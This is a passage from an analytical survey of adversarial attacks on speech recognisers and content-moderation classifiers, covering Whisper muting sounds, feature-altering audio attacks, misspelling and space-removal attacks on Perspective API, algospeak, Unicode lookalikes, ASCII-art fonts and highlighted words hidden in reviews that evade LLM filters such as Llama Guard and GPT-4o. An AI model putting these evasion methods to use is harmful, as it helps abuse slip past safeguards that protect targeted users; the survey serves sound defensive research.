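The guarantee holds against any attack method, including unknown ones, if the perturbation is smaller than R. A two-second recording has 32,000 measurements, so the random noise has a total size of about σ × √32,000, or 179σ. With p at 90%, R is about 140 times smaller than that. Olivier and Raj's lighter noise usually had between a fifth and a third of the speech's amplitude, which puts R near 0.2% of the speech's amplitude. The attack on the undefended recogniser needed 4%, so the protection they measured goes far beyond what the guarantee covers.

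It also doesn't guarantee a correct transcript. The sentence s can be wrong to begin with, and an allowance of one word in six would let "lock" become "unlock". A probability guaranteed only to be above one half gives weak assurance for a single transcription. Estimating p with any confidence takes thousands of transcriptions of each recording, which Olivier and Raj call an open problem for large recognisers. A small R doesn't cover changes that are numerically large but minor to a listener, such as a little echo or a slightly different voice.

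### Regenerating the speech

Random noise makes a recogniser's job harder, so an obvious next step is to take the noise out again before transcribing. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, did this with a method they call AudioPure. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn noise into realistic sound by removing a little of the noise at a time. AudioPure starts partway through that process. It mixes the recording with some random noise,

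noisy recording = √a × recording + √(1 − a) × random noise

with a close to 1, and then runs the model's remaining steps to produce clean speech. The noise is supposed to drown the perturbation, and the model, which learned from ordinary speech, has no reason to put it back. Too much noise would drown the words as well.

The defence doesn't require retraining the recogniser. Wu and colleagues found that it worked better on the sound wave than on a picture of its frequencies, which a method adapted directly from images would use. They let the attacker compute gradients through the entire cleaning process, and report accuracy up to 20 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on attacked examples. However, they tested it only on recognising single spoken commands from a short list, a task that can tolerate distortions that would make a full sentence hard to transcribe.

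### A filter against muting

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested the simplest defence, a filter that removes high frequencies, against the short sounds that make Whisper return an empty transcript. They first made the attack less noticeable. At a quarter of the amplitude that Raina and colleagues used, a sound still emptied every transcript from Whisper's tiny English model and 98% of those from the small one.

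Wong and Shen also relaxed the goal. In partial suppression, the sound has to make the end-of-text token likely somewhere in the first few tokens, not necessarily the first. On the tiny model, a sound less than half the original length emptied 88% of transcripts under this goal, compared with 38% under the stricter one. On the small model, it emptied none, compared with 69%. Wong and Shen say their search on the small model had not settled on a solution. They still call partial suppression the better attack, but their results support this only for the tiny model. Their final comparison doesn't help, because its figures for the small model seem inconsistent: 99.5% empty transcripts and an average length of 123 tokens.

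They tested the filter only on the tiny model, and only against sounds that aim for complete suppression. These are some of the results on recorded talks:

| Filter removes most sound above | Empty transcripts, attacked | Word error rate, attacked | Word error rate, not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| 5 kHz | 55% | 79% | 56% |
| 5.5 kHz | 69% | 85% | 57% |
| 6.5 kHz | 37% | 72% | 57% |
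| 7 kHz | 35% | 80% | 56% |
| 7.5 kHz | 99.5% | 100% | 56% |

The filter did not worsen recognition of clean speech and at best recovered about two thirds of the transcripts, though many of their words were wrong. The pattern is strange because a filter at 5 kHz removes nearly everything that a filter at 7 kHz does and more, so it should stop the attack at least as well. Wong and Shen ran most tests only once, so some of this may be chance. Their error rate on unattacked talks is also suspiciously high, since the same model scored about 37% elsewhere in the paper. A kind of compression common in telephony had no effect on the attack.

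Wong and Shen didn't test the filter against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could run the filter during the search, as Yang and colleagues did with their alterations in 2018, and look for a muting sound at lower frequencies.

### Changing the speech instead of adding noise

These defences all assume that an attack adds something small to a recording. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates a new recording instead. It first runs the original through a speech encoder, a network that describes each moment by features such as which sound the speaker is making. It then shifts these features slightly and turns them back into sound with another network, a vocoder. The attack uses gradients passed back from the recogniser through the vocoder to find the shift that makes the correct transcript least likely. It also penalises jittery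 features and excess high-frequency sound.

The altered recording contains no separate layer of noise for a filter to remove. Every sample may have changed, so the alteration exceeds the limit covered by the smoothing guarantee. Because the recording still resembles someone speaking, a model that regenerates natural speech may well keep the changes.

Liao and colleagues computed their attacks on Whisper small and tested them on the same model behind three defences. The figures are word error rates on English audiobooks:

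| Attack | No defence | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Standard gradient attack | 61% | 16% | 15% | 8% |
| Gradient attack designed to transfer | 79% | 42% | 55% | 42% |
| Muting sound | 99.5% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Altered features | 75% | 68% | 57% | 71% |

None of the attackers had adapted their attacks to the defences. The muting sound mostly failed against all three, including a low-pass filter, which did far better here than in Wong and Shen's test. The filter and AudioPure barely weakened the altered features, but against WaveGuard the altered features beat the best older attack by less than two points. Liao and colleagues also used WaveGuard to clean the audio, although it is designed to detect attacks, and they don't report how many of their recordings it would have flagged.

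No defence made transcripts of clean English speech much less accurate. For Mandarin, the paper reports that AudioPure raised the character error rate on unattacked speech from 6.3% to 27.7%. The 27.7% may be a mistake, because the paper reports only 6.0% for AudioPure on Mandarin recordings with a muting sound, and an attack shouldn't improve a transcript.

The gap between altering features and the best older attack was widest on versions of Whisper trained on attacked recordings, a defence called adversarial training. Error rates were 67% to 71% with altered features and 30% to 39% with the older attack. Recordings made with altered features also transferred unusually well to other models, raising the error rate to 53% on Whisper large and to about 40% on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, whose designs are quite different from Whisper's.

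Rebuilding the voice doesn't by itself explain the errors, since recordings rebuilt the same way without the attack had an error rate of 6.6%. People could also understand the attacked versions, which ten volunteers transcribed with an error rate of 5.5%. The volunteers heard no difference from the original in 86% of pairs, though the study gives no comparable figure for pairs of identical clips.

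When the researchers played 100 attacked recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones, the error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for ordinary recordings. They ran the test indoors with three speakers and call it preliminary. The attack only garbles transcripts, and they haven't shown that it can make the system output a chosen sentence or that it works on a commercial service.

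## Google's Perspective API and misspelled insults

Misspelling an insult in a written comment can be enough to get it past a moderation classifier. Some of the earliest evidence comes from Perspective, a free service that Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched in February 2017. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

### What the score means

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, says Perspective scores a comment by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Perspective also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity, and it came to cover 18 languages.

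Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw scaled the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic, a far higher share than most websites receive. If the scores were perfectly accurate on that set, and only 5% of a site's comments were toxic, a comment scored at 0.7 would have about an 11% chance of being toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) instead explains a score of 0.7 as meaning that seven in ten readers would find the comment toxic. The score also doesn't measure severity, so a comment scored at 0.9 isn't necessarily a worse insult than one scored at 0.7.

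*The New York Times* tested Perspective before its launch. Its moderators were reading about 11,000 comments a day, so the paper could open only a tenth of its articles to comments. Vox Media and the Spanish newspaper *El País* later adopted the service too. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Researchers used it to measure incivility on social media, remove toxic text from the training data of language models, and grade what those models wrote. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it.

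Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised against using it for automatic moderation because "the models make too many errors". It suggested using the scores to help moderators choose what to read first, or to give commenters a second opinion before they post. The comment software in Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* did both. If a comment scored above 0.8, the default threshold, the software warned the commenter and allowed one revision. If the revised comment scored below the threshold, it appeared at once; otherwise it went to a moderator. The warning gives a well-meaning commenter a chance to calm down, but an abusive one also learns from it that the first spelling was caught and can try another.

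### Nine insults from a demonstration page

On 24 February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine insulting sentences from Perspective's own demonstration page and altered the insults in them. They could see only the scores, so this was a black-box attack. They doubled a letter, swapped two letters, or put full stops or spaces inside a word. They also made a second version of each sentence by adding "not", to see whether Perspective would recognise that it no longer insulted anyone. These are four of the nine:

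| Sentence | Original score | Insult misspelled | "Not" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | 17% | 83% |
| "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" | 91% | 11% | 84% |
| "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron" | 80% | 13% | 65% |
| A comment on climate change that ends by calling doubters idiots | 84% | 20% | 73% |

Across all nine sentences, a misspelling lowered the average score from 85% to 14%, while adding "not" lowered it only to 76%. The misspelling therefore changed the score about eight times as much as the negation, even though only the negation reversed the meaning. Some of the negated sentences are odd, and one or two might still annoy someone, but none deserves a score of 84%. All these figures are for the February 2017 model, which Google soon changed.

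An attack success rate can't be calculated from nine hand-picked successes. Hosseini and colleagues report that Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings of toxic words, so an attacker had to try several. But a misspelling that worked in one sentence usually worked in others, so an attacker could collect the successful ones in a dictionary and reuse them.

The researchers suggested training the classifier on misspelled insults, though they doubted that anyone could cover every variant of every word. They also suggested running a spell-checker first, which might increase false alarms, and temporarily blocking users whose comments kept failing moderation. Blocking would stop the repeated attempts the attack requires, but not somebody who already has a dictionary of misspellings that work.

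### Lost evidence and diluted evidence

A very simple classifier can produce the same pattern. Suppose it gives each word in its vocabulary a weight, adds the weights to a starting value b, and turns the total into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), where total = b + the sum of the word weights

Let b be −2, and suppose that training has given "idiot" a weight of 4, "not" a weight of −0.5, friendly words −1 each, and neutral words 0. These numbers are invented:

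| Comment contains | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Idiot" and neutral words | 2 | 88% |
| The same, with "not" added | 1.5 | 82% |
| The same, with "idiot" misspelled | −2 | 12% |
| "Idiot", neutral words and three friendly words | −1 | 27% |

The misspelled word was not in the classifier's training data, so it has no weight, and the only evidence of an insult disappears. Spaces or full stops inside the word have much the same effect, because they split it into fragments that appear in all kinds of comments. Adding "not" subtracts half a point wherever it appears, since the classifier doesn't connect it with the word it negates. Friendly words leave the evidence of an insult in place but outweigh it.

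Perspective reacted strongly to single words. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) inserted a common swear word into friendly sentences, which raised the toxicity score for "I love you" from 0.02 to 0.77.

### Removing the spaces and adding a friendly word

Gröndahl and colleagues also rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from earlier papers and attacked them with simple programs that didn't need the models' parameters. Two of the classifiers processed comments as overlapping runs of one to five characters and were trained on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, some containing personal attacks. The other five processed whole words or short sequences of words and were trained on three collections of tweets, the largest with about 25,000. One collection's labels separated hate speech from merely offensive tweets, another's marked racism and sexism, and the third's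 concentrated on hatred of refugees and Muslims.

The researchers measured each attack by its effect on the F1 score for hateful messages, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that catches nothing. For each attack in this table, the first number is the F1 score under attack, and the second is the score after the researchers had retrained the classifier on altered copies of its training data:

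| Classifier | No attack | Letters swapped within words | All spaces removed | Common words added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.71 | 0.54 / 0.75 | 0.48 / 0.68 |
| Characters, neural network | 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.50 / 0.72 |
| Words, LSTM network | 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.66 | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.68 |
| Words, CNN+GRU network | 0.76 | 0.27 / 0.67 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.64 / 0.75 |
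| Words, logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.42 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.44 |

Removing the spaces was the most damaging attack on the word-based classifiers. It turns a whole comment into one long unknown word, and the classifier gives every such comment the same label. Retraining can't fix this, because the next comment without spaces will be a different unknown word.

A classifier that reads characters loses much less. "Ridiculous" contains eight runs of three letters, and if somebody swaps the "c" and the "u" in the middle, four of them survive. Without spaces, the runs inside each word all survive and only those that cross a word boundary change. The researchers could also remove the spaces from both the training data and the incoming comments, which made this attack pointless and cost at most three points of F1 on ordinary text. (One point here is 0.01.)

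The comparison isn't entirely fair to the word-based classifiers, since they were trained on tweets and the character-based ones on longer Wikipedia comments. Gröndahl and colleagues found that the training data greatly affected how well a classifier withstood attacks. But a word-based classifier would fail on text without spaces whatever its training data.

Reading characters did not protect classifiers against added words. Both character-based classifiers lost about a third of their score when between 10 and 50 common English words were added to the end of each message. Only the word-based logistic regression's score hardly changed. That classifier had three labels, and most of its training tweets were offensive but not hateful. Common words don't suggest that a tweet is offensive, so adding them couldn't make the classifier more likely to choose that label.

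Retraining recovered most of the loss from swapped letters and added words. But the retrained classifiers were tested only against the same programs that had altered their training data, and an attacker could switch to another kind of edit. A spell-checker helped about as much as retraining on some classifiers and much less on others. On swapped letters, it raised the LSTM's score from 0.40 to 0.67, but it raised the score of a CNN+GRU network trained on the tweets about refugees and Muslims only from 0.23 to 0.43.

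The attack that gave the paper its title removes all the spaces and adds one friendly word, "love". The scores of all five word-based classifiers fell to 0.01 or below, and those of the character-based ones fell to 0.52 and 0.55. Removing the spaces alone had already lowered the character-based scores to 0.54 and 0.56, so "love" contributed very little. The researchers had included it in case a classifier treated unknown words as a sign of hate.

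They then retested the nine sentences from 2017 on Perspective. The misspellings that had scored between 0.02 and 0.20 now scored between 0.38 and 0.94. Google had clearly changed the model, though it may have done so with these published examples in mind. Even so, a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would have missed six of the nine.

Removing the spaces and adding the friendly word lowered all nine sentences' scores to below 0.40, a range Perspective labelled as unlikely to be toxic. Eight scored 0.35 or 0.37, although the sentences had little in common. Hosseini and colleagues had noticed that Perspective gave most misspelled and random words a score of 34%. Perhaps the model returned scores near 0.35 when it recognised almost nothing. The friendly word may have mattered more for Perspective than for the other classifiers, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

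Neither team asked people to read the altered text. This omission hardly matters for a swapped letter, but Gröndahl and colleagues concede that a comment without spaces takes some effort to read. They assume that an abusive author cares mainly about getting the message across.

They also thought the effect of added words showed that hate speech detection shouldn't be treated as ordinary classification. A classifier weighs all of the text, so enough harmless material can outweigh the hateful part, whereas a person would still recognize a threat followed by a friendly paragraph. The researchers suggested looking only for signs of hate, perhaps by returning to keyword lists. Adding harmless words doesn't stop a keyword list from finding a match, but the list doesn't account for who is using a word or why.

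### A model that reads bytes

Jigsaw and Google addressed the spelling problem with a model that has no fixed vocabulary. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes this multilingual model, which reads each comment as bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. An ordinary English letter takes one byte, and a letter in another script takes two or more.

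Single bytes carry little meaning, so the model learns how to group them. At each position it considers the blocks of one, two, three and four bytes there, and represents each block by a vector X. A small scoring network then gives the four blocks shares P that add up to 1, and the model mixes them:

mixture = P₁X₁ + P₂X₂ + P₃X₃ + P₄X₄

The model halves the length of the sequence by averaging neighbouring mixtures, then passes the result to a standard neural network. Since the shares depend on the text, a strange spelling produces a different mixture instead of an "unknown" token. The model first learned to fill in missing stretches of text in billions of online comments and a large multilingual collection of web pages, and then learned to detect toxicity from 38 million labelled comments.

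To test the byte-based model on altered spellings, the researchers listed readable substitutes, such as digits and symbols, for every letter of the alphabet. They then randomly replaced between 10% and 50% of the letters in a set of English comments. They compared models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. All the models did about equally well on the original comments and worse as more letters changed. At every level of alteration, the byte-based model did better than the existing Perspective service and two models with fixed vocabularies.

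After further training on comments with 30% of the letters altered, the byte-based model reached an AUC of 86.0%, about the same as on normal spelling. One of the rival models, a small version of Google's mT5, reached 84.5% after the same training, 2.1 points below its own result on normal spelling. The training reduced the byte-based model's advantage to 1.5 points, so reading bytes helped most with altered spellings the model had not been trained on.

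The researchers say this test doesn't represent real attacks. It altered letters throughout each comment, while someone trying to evade the filter would change only the offending words and could keep trying until the score dropped. The test also didn't add friendly words, and reading bytes gives no obvious protection against those. On a separate test of veiled insults, spelled normally, the byte-based model scored 60% to 61%, hardly better than guessing and no better than the larger mT5. Random substitution also doesn't cover the problems raised by lookalike characters from other alphabets and letters drawn as pictures.

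Jigsaw deployed the model in December 2021, but only for ten new languages. English, the language of the attacks in 2017 and 2018, stayed on the older model for the time being. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) later tested Perspective on toxic sentences designed to be hard to detect, and still found "troubling shortcomings". They mention the 2022 paper as a recent update, though Jigsaw may not yet have moved English to the new model by the time of their test.

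### Flagging people who object to hate

A filter can get better at catching misspelled slurs and still wrongly flag harmless uses of the same words. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) measures both kinds of error with 3,728 short test messages written for the purpose. Many of the harmless ones differ from a hateful message by only a few words. Trained annotators agreed almost perfectly on which messages were hateful.

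The researchers tested Perspective in December 2020, before the byte-based model. They used its score for identity attacks, because toxicity is a broader idea than hate speech, and counted anything above 50% as flagged. Perspective judged 89.5% of the hateful messages correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. These are some of the results behind those averages:

| Type of message | Correct label | Judged correctly |
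|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | Hateful | 100% |
| Hate with neighbouring letters swapped | Hateful | 89% |
| Hate with missing spaces | Hateful | 80% |
| Hate with digits in place of letters | Hateful | 68% |
| Praise for a group | Harmless | 54% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the people they target | Harmless | 28% |
| Objections to hate that quote it | Harmless | 16% |
| Negated hate, such as saying that no Muslim deserves to die | Harmless | 4% |

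By this test, Perspective had become fairly good at catching misspelled hate, and it usually did better than the two academic classifiers Röttger and colleagues also tested. But it still mishandled negation, as Hosseini and colleagues had found in 2017. It flagged nearly every message that denied a hateful statement, and more than four in five that quoted one to object to it. It also flagged every reclaimed use of three of the five slurs tested.

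These figures aren't false-positive rates for real traffic, because the researchers chose harmless messages that a filter might confuse with hate. Perspective also did well in one area where it might have relied on keywords, correctly passing 98% of messages that contained swearing but attacked nobody. When Gröndahl and colleagues added a swear word to "I love you", the toxicity score rose, but that score is meant to cover rudeness. A site's choice of score therefore determines which users it flags by mistake.

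Part of the cause is the comments Perspective was trained on. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that most of the training comments mentioning a race, religion or gender were toxic, and that people had mostly labelled them correctly, so the model learned to associate the mention itself with toxicity. In an early evaluation that Jigsaw published, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective was too quick to flag African-American English, but nobody outside Jigsaw can say why, because Jigsaw never published who the annotators were.

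Röttger and colleagues propose training on more examples of counter-speech, negated hate and reclaimed slurs, and warn that the extra data could introduce other biases. Attackers could also imitate these examples. If a filter learns to pass any slur that appears next to an objection, people can get abuse past it by adding an objection.

### The end of the service

In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026. It planned to stop accepting requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It offers no direct help with moving to another service and doesn't recommend a replacement, saying only that Perspective inspired "various tools" now available.

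Hartmann and colleagues reviewed some of the alternatives without testing them. Detoxify, an open model that many researchers use, was trained on data that Jigsaw had released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it treats swearing as toxic whatever the author meant. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind its standard name may change from one month to the next. Other models, such as Llama Guard, let the operator write the rule, so the result depends on the wording.

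Unannounced changes had already made Perspective's scores hard to compare over time. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of text prompts with a later version, the number counted as toxic fell by 49%. Any claim that a trick does or doesn't fool Perspective therefore needs to include the date of the test.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that later classifiers can be compared with it. After Perspective closes, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to use it to score new misspellings.

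## Spelling meant for human eyes and ears

On TikTok, people write "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex". Linguists and journalists call this algospeak, from "algorithm" and "speak". Its users want as many readers as possible to understand it and only the platform's software to miss the meaning, whereas a secret code normally hides a message from other people. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) defines algospeak as language whose form people alter so that readers can still recover the meaning but automated moderation is less likely to.

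### Why people disguise words

In June and July 2022, 19 TikTok creators explained in interviews why they used algospeak. Some made videos about sex education or LGBTQ+ life, others about comedy, books or pole dancing. One, who taught about sexual assault, said TikTok had removed a video for harassment because the word "harassment" appeared in it. A version with the word disguised stayed up. Many of the creators believed TikTok's software reacted to single words regardless of context. Some also wrote notes for the software, such as a caption claiming the body on screen was fake, so that it wouldn't mistake light clothing for nudity.

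The creators guessed at TikTok's rules from which of their videos disappeared, and their guesses differed. One discussed abortion rights openly and was surprised that others thought they needed a code word. A video can also lose its audience without breaking any rule. According to *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), the recommendation system may stop showing posts by LGBTQ+ creators because similar posts drew negative reactions, and respelling a word might not prevent this.

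These interviews can't show how common harmless motives are, because the interviewers excluded videos with graphic violence, nudity, crime or extremism when recruiting participants. The 70 algospeak terms they had collected beforehand were more mixed, with terms for autism, abortion, sexual assault and Ukraine, but also for cocaine, the QAnon conspiracy movement and a racial slur. Extremists and communities that promote eating disorders also use coded language, and spammers benefit from the same tricks.

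Calhoun and Fawcett (2023) found in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* that TikTok users most often disguised words about race, gender and sex. The habit has since spread to posts that TikTok is unlikely to remove, where people use it to be funny or to signal their politics. Others avoid whole topics. *Among the New Words*, a feature in the journal *American Speech*, describes people avoiding anything close to a word they assume is banned.

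Disguised spelling is also common on Chinese platforms, where people often replace a character with one that sounds similar. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected such comments from RedNote, a large Chinese social network. People had often changed the spelling in offensive comments to get past moderation, while the changes in harmless ones mostly came from wordplay or typing mistakes. Odd spelling is therefore poor evidence that a post breaks a rule, and filtering has to take into account what the post means.

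### Recovering meaning by sight

*Bad Characters* (Boucher et al., 2021) showed that some changes to a text's character codes leave it looking the same. For example, the Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look alike in most fonts but have different codes. Unicode, the standard that assigns the codes, also includes characters with no visible form, such as one that tells software not to join two neighbouring letters. Placed inside a word, this character can make the tokeniser split the word without changing how it looks to the reader. The paper also described how control characters can reorder or delete text on the screen.

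People can also draw large letters out of small symbols, a form of ASCII art. Each letter spans several lines of text, but a language model receives those lines one after another as a single sequence, so the parts of a letter end up far apart. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2024), in *Read Over the Lines*, built a test called ToxASCII from 269 such fonts, picked by hand for legibility. They wrote 26 toxic phrases in each font and gave them to ten language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

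The attack success rate was 100% on every model, which appears to mean that no model ever recognised the phrase. The models often misread it as "hello" or "hello world". Three dedicated filters, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, also found nothing toxic. Replacing letters with lookalikes worked much less consistently, succeeding 28% of the time on OpenAI's o1-preview and 41% on GPT-4o, but 100% on three of the open models. The version published in 2025, *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art*, also reports a perfect success rate. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers caution that later ones may do better.

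Most of the models could detect ASCII art even when they couldn't read it. A platform could therefore block all of it, though this would also remove harmless pictures. Berezin and colleagues designed two fonts to evade such a block. One forms its letters from markers that language models normally use for control, and the other from ordinary sentences in small type. GPT-4o detected every drawing in the usual fonts, but only 16% of those made of markers and none of those made of sentences.

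In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as filters. They spread the words of a short harmful sentence through a glowing review of a hotel or film, and emphasised those words with bold type, colour or capitals. A person notices the emphasised words and reads them as a sentence, while the filter receives a long, mostly friendly text.

First, 120 people compared 108 layouts in pairs. Another 250 people then read texts in the 21 best layouts and typed out any harmful words they found. After the researchers had checked the answers, recognition ranged from 72% to 92% depending on the layout. The table shows how often six of the filters caught hateful messages before and after the researchers applied the layout that people recognised best:

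| System | Unaltered message | Spread through a review |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 91% | 0% |
| Perspective | 78% | 2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 96% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 4% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 87% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 12% |

The paper reports that detection fell below 1% when the attacker could try three layouts, but four older open classifiers that the team tested separately still caught 12% to 16% of the messages after three tries.

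Much of the effect comes from the friendly text. Mixing the harmful words into a review without highlighting them got about 70% of messages past Perspective, and highlighting raised this to 99%. Gröndahl and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2018 when they added common words to hateful messages. It is less clear why highlighting would affect a filter that receives only characters. Perhaps the codes that produce the highlighting reached the filter too.

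The 92% is probably higher than it would be in everyday use, because the participants knew they were looking for harmful content. In a separate check with harmless texts, people reported harmful content only about 3% of the time, so the participants weren't simply answering "yes" to everything.

Yang and colleagues also tested three older attacks, which change letters or swap in similar words, on the same messages. At most 10% of the altered messages got past GPT-4o, not much more than the share of unaltered ones it missed. A small open filter, ShieldGemma 2B, missed 62%. Simple misspellings have therefore become much less effective against the stronger models, though not against every filter in use.

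### Recovering meaning by sound

Chinese words are easy to disguise by sound because each character stands for a syllable and many characters sound the same. One RedNote comment literally means that a building is sheltered from the wind, but read aloud it sounds like "this idiot has gone crazy". Every character is correct and the sentence makes sense, so nothing looks misspelled. Other writers use digits such as 4, which sounds like the word for "die" apart from its tone, the rise or fall in pitch that distinguishes Chinese words.

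Guo and colleagues kept 500 RedNote comments with a substitution of this kind, half of them offensive and half harmless. Three native speakers labelled them and agreed well. The researchers then asked seven language models whether each comment was offensive. They also tried two changes on some of the models. The first was to have the model reason step by step before answering. The second was to add the comment's pronunciation in Pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in Latin letters, without the marks that show tone. These are some of the results:

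| Model and method | Offensive comments caught (of 250) | Harmless comments flagged (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 109 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 93 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, with Pinyin | 125 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 131 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning first | 101 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with Pinyin | 145 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 136 | 19 |

Pinyin helped both models tested with it, but GPT-4o still missed half of the offensive comments and Qwen2.5-32B missed 42%. The paper's claim that Pinyin "recovers much of the lost accuracy" is too strong. The main results also don't include the same comments in ordinary spelling, so they don't show how much the disguise reduced accuracy.

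Reasoning made the models worse at catching offensive comments because they reasoned about the literal words. GPT-4o described the sentence about the sheltered building as ordinary and reported finding no homophones.

Swapping one Chinese character for another was the hardest disguise to detect. The largest Qwen model had an F1 score of 0.57 on these comments, compared with 0.89 on comments that used Latin letters instead. A likely reason is that Latin letters stand out in a Chinese sentence, which gives the model a clue that something is missing.

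An earlier study, *ToxiCloakCN* (2024), also gave language models Pinyin, but used a rule-based program to substitute the homophones. Guo and colleagues report that the study concluded Pinyin was ineffective. Their own result may differ because they used comments written by people, or because they used different models. Their result comes from only two models, and the improvement was 16 comments for one and 14 for the other.

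### Recovering meaning from shared knowledge

A code word is an ordinary word, spelled correctly, that a community uses to mean something else. Some TikTok users write "accountant" for "sex worker". The word's look and sound don't reveal the intended meaning, so a reader has to know the code or guess it from the rest of the post.

Fillies and colleagues compared code words with other ways of disguising words. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered one to five of the most telling words in each, using seven methods. They asked language models whether each statement was misinformation. It took an average of 2.7 code words to get half of the statements past GPT-4o-mini, compared with 4.4 paraphrases or 5.2 phonetic spellings. The model still flagged more than 80% of the statements when five words were misspelled.

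In a second test, the researchers asked the models to restore the original words. GPT-4o-mini did so for most misspellings and phonetic spellings, but for only 40% of the statements with a single code word. Fillies and colleagues conclude that people who disguise their words more heavily evade more filters, but fewer readers understand them.

That conclusion is plausible, but the study tested only language models. People who share a code might understand a post that GPT-4o-mini can't, but strangers might do no better than the model. If few people can decode a statement, getting it past the model does little for the person spreading it. The results are therefore better evidence of what GPT-4o-mini can decode than of the gap between software and human readers.

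For *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), two annotators read 2,000 real social media posts (1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts) and marked every expression that hid its meaning. They found at least one in 44.8% of the posts. This percentage doesn't measure how common such expressions are in general, because the researchers deliberately included many posts with known terms.

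The team asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 to find the same expressions, with and without a description of 11 ways to hide a meaning:

| Model | Posts judged correctly, without / with the description | Hidden expressions found, without / with the description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% / 84% | 48% / 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% / 83% | 62% / 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 80% / 83% | 53% / 59% |

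A program that always answered "nothing hidden" would have judged 55% of the posts correctly. The description helped, but even with it, all three models missed at least a third of the expressions. With two older descriptions, which cover fewer methods, every model was less accurate than with no description. Perhaps the models overlooked methods that those descriptions didn't mention.

Finding a hidden expression is only part of a moderator's job. Firoozfar and colleagues deliberately ignored why people used such expressions, so a sex educator's post and a pornographer's could both count as correct detections. A platform would still have to work out what each post means and decide whether that meaning breaks its rules.

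### Four repairs and what they damage

A platform can normalise a post, converting unusual characters into standard ones, before its filter reads it. Unicode defines a conversion that turns circled letters into plain ones, which undoes one of the styles that Yang and colleagues tested, but it also turns "10²" into "102". It doesn't convert Cyrillic letters into Latin ones, so a platform needs another table for lookalikes. Applying that table to every post would garble Russian, turning "сор" (litter) into the English word "cop". Converting only words that mix the two alphabets spares most Russian text, but misses an English word written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes.

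Deleting invisible characters causes similar trouble. Persian uses one inside many ordinary words, and some emoji are simpler emoji joined by an invisible character. A platform can limit the damage by giving the filter a cleaned copy and publishing the original. Readers then see the post as its author wrote it, though the filter may still misjudge the altered copy.

Removing bold type and colour only from the filter's copy would leave the emphasis visible to readers, and the friendly text would still dilute the harmful words. Removing them from the published post as well would take away the cue readers rely on, but also harmless emphasis. Capitals would survive either way, and about 80% of readers recognised the harmful words in one of the layouts that used only capitals. Normalisation also does not affect ASCII art drawn with ordinary symbols, homophones that are ordinary characters, or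 code words.

If software turns a post into a picture and reads the words from it, invisible characters disappear and a lookalike letter looks like the letter it replaces. In principle this should also help with ASCII art, but Berezin and colleagues got inconsistent results from two programs that read text in images. They also gave models that accept images screenshots of large letters built from small sentences, and the models read the sentences but ignored the letters.

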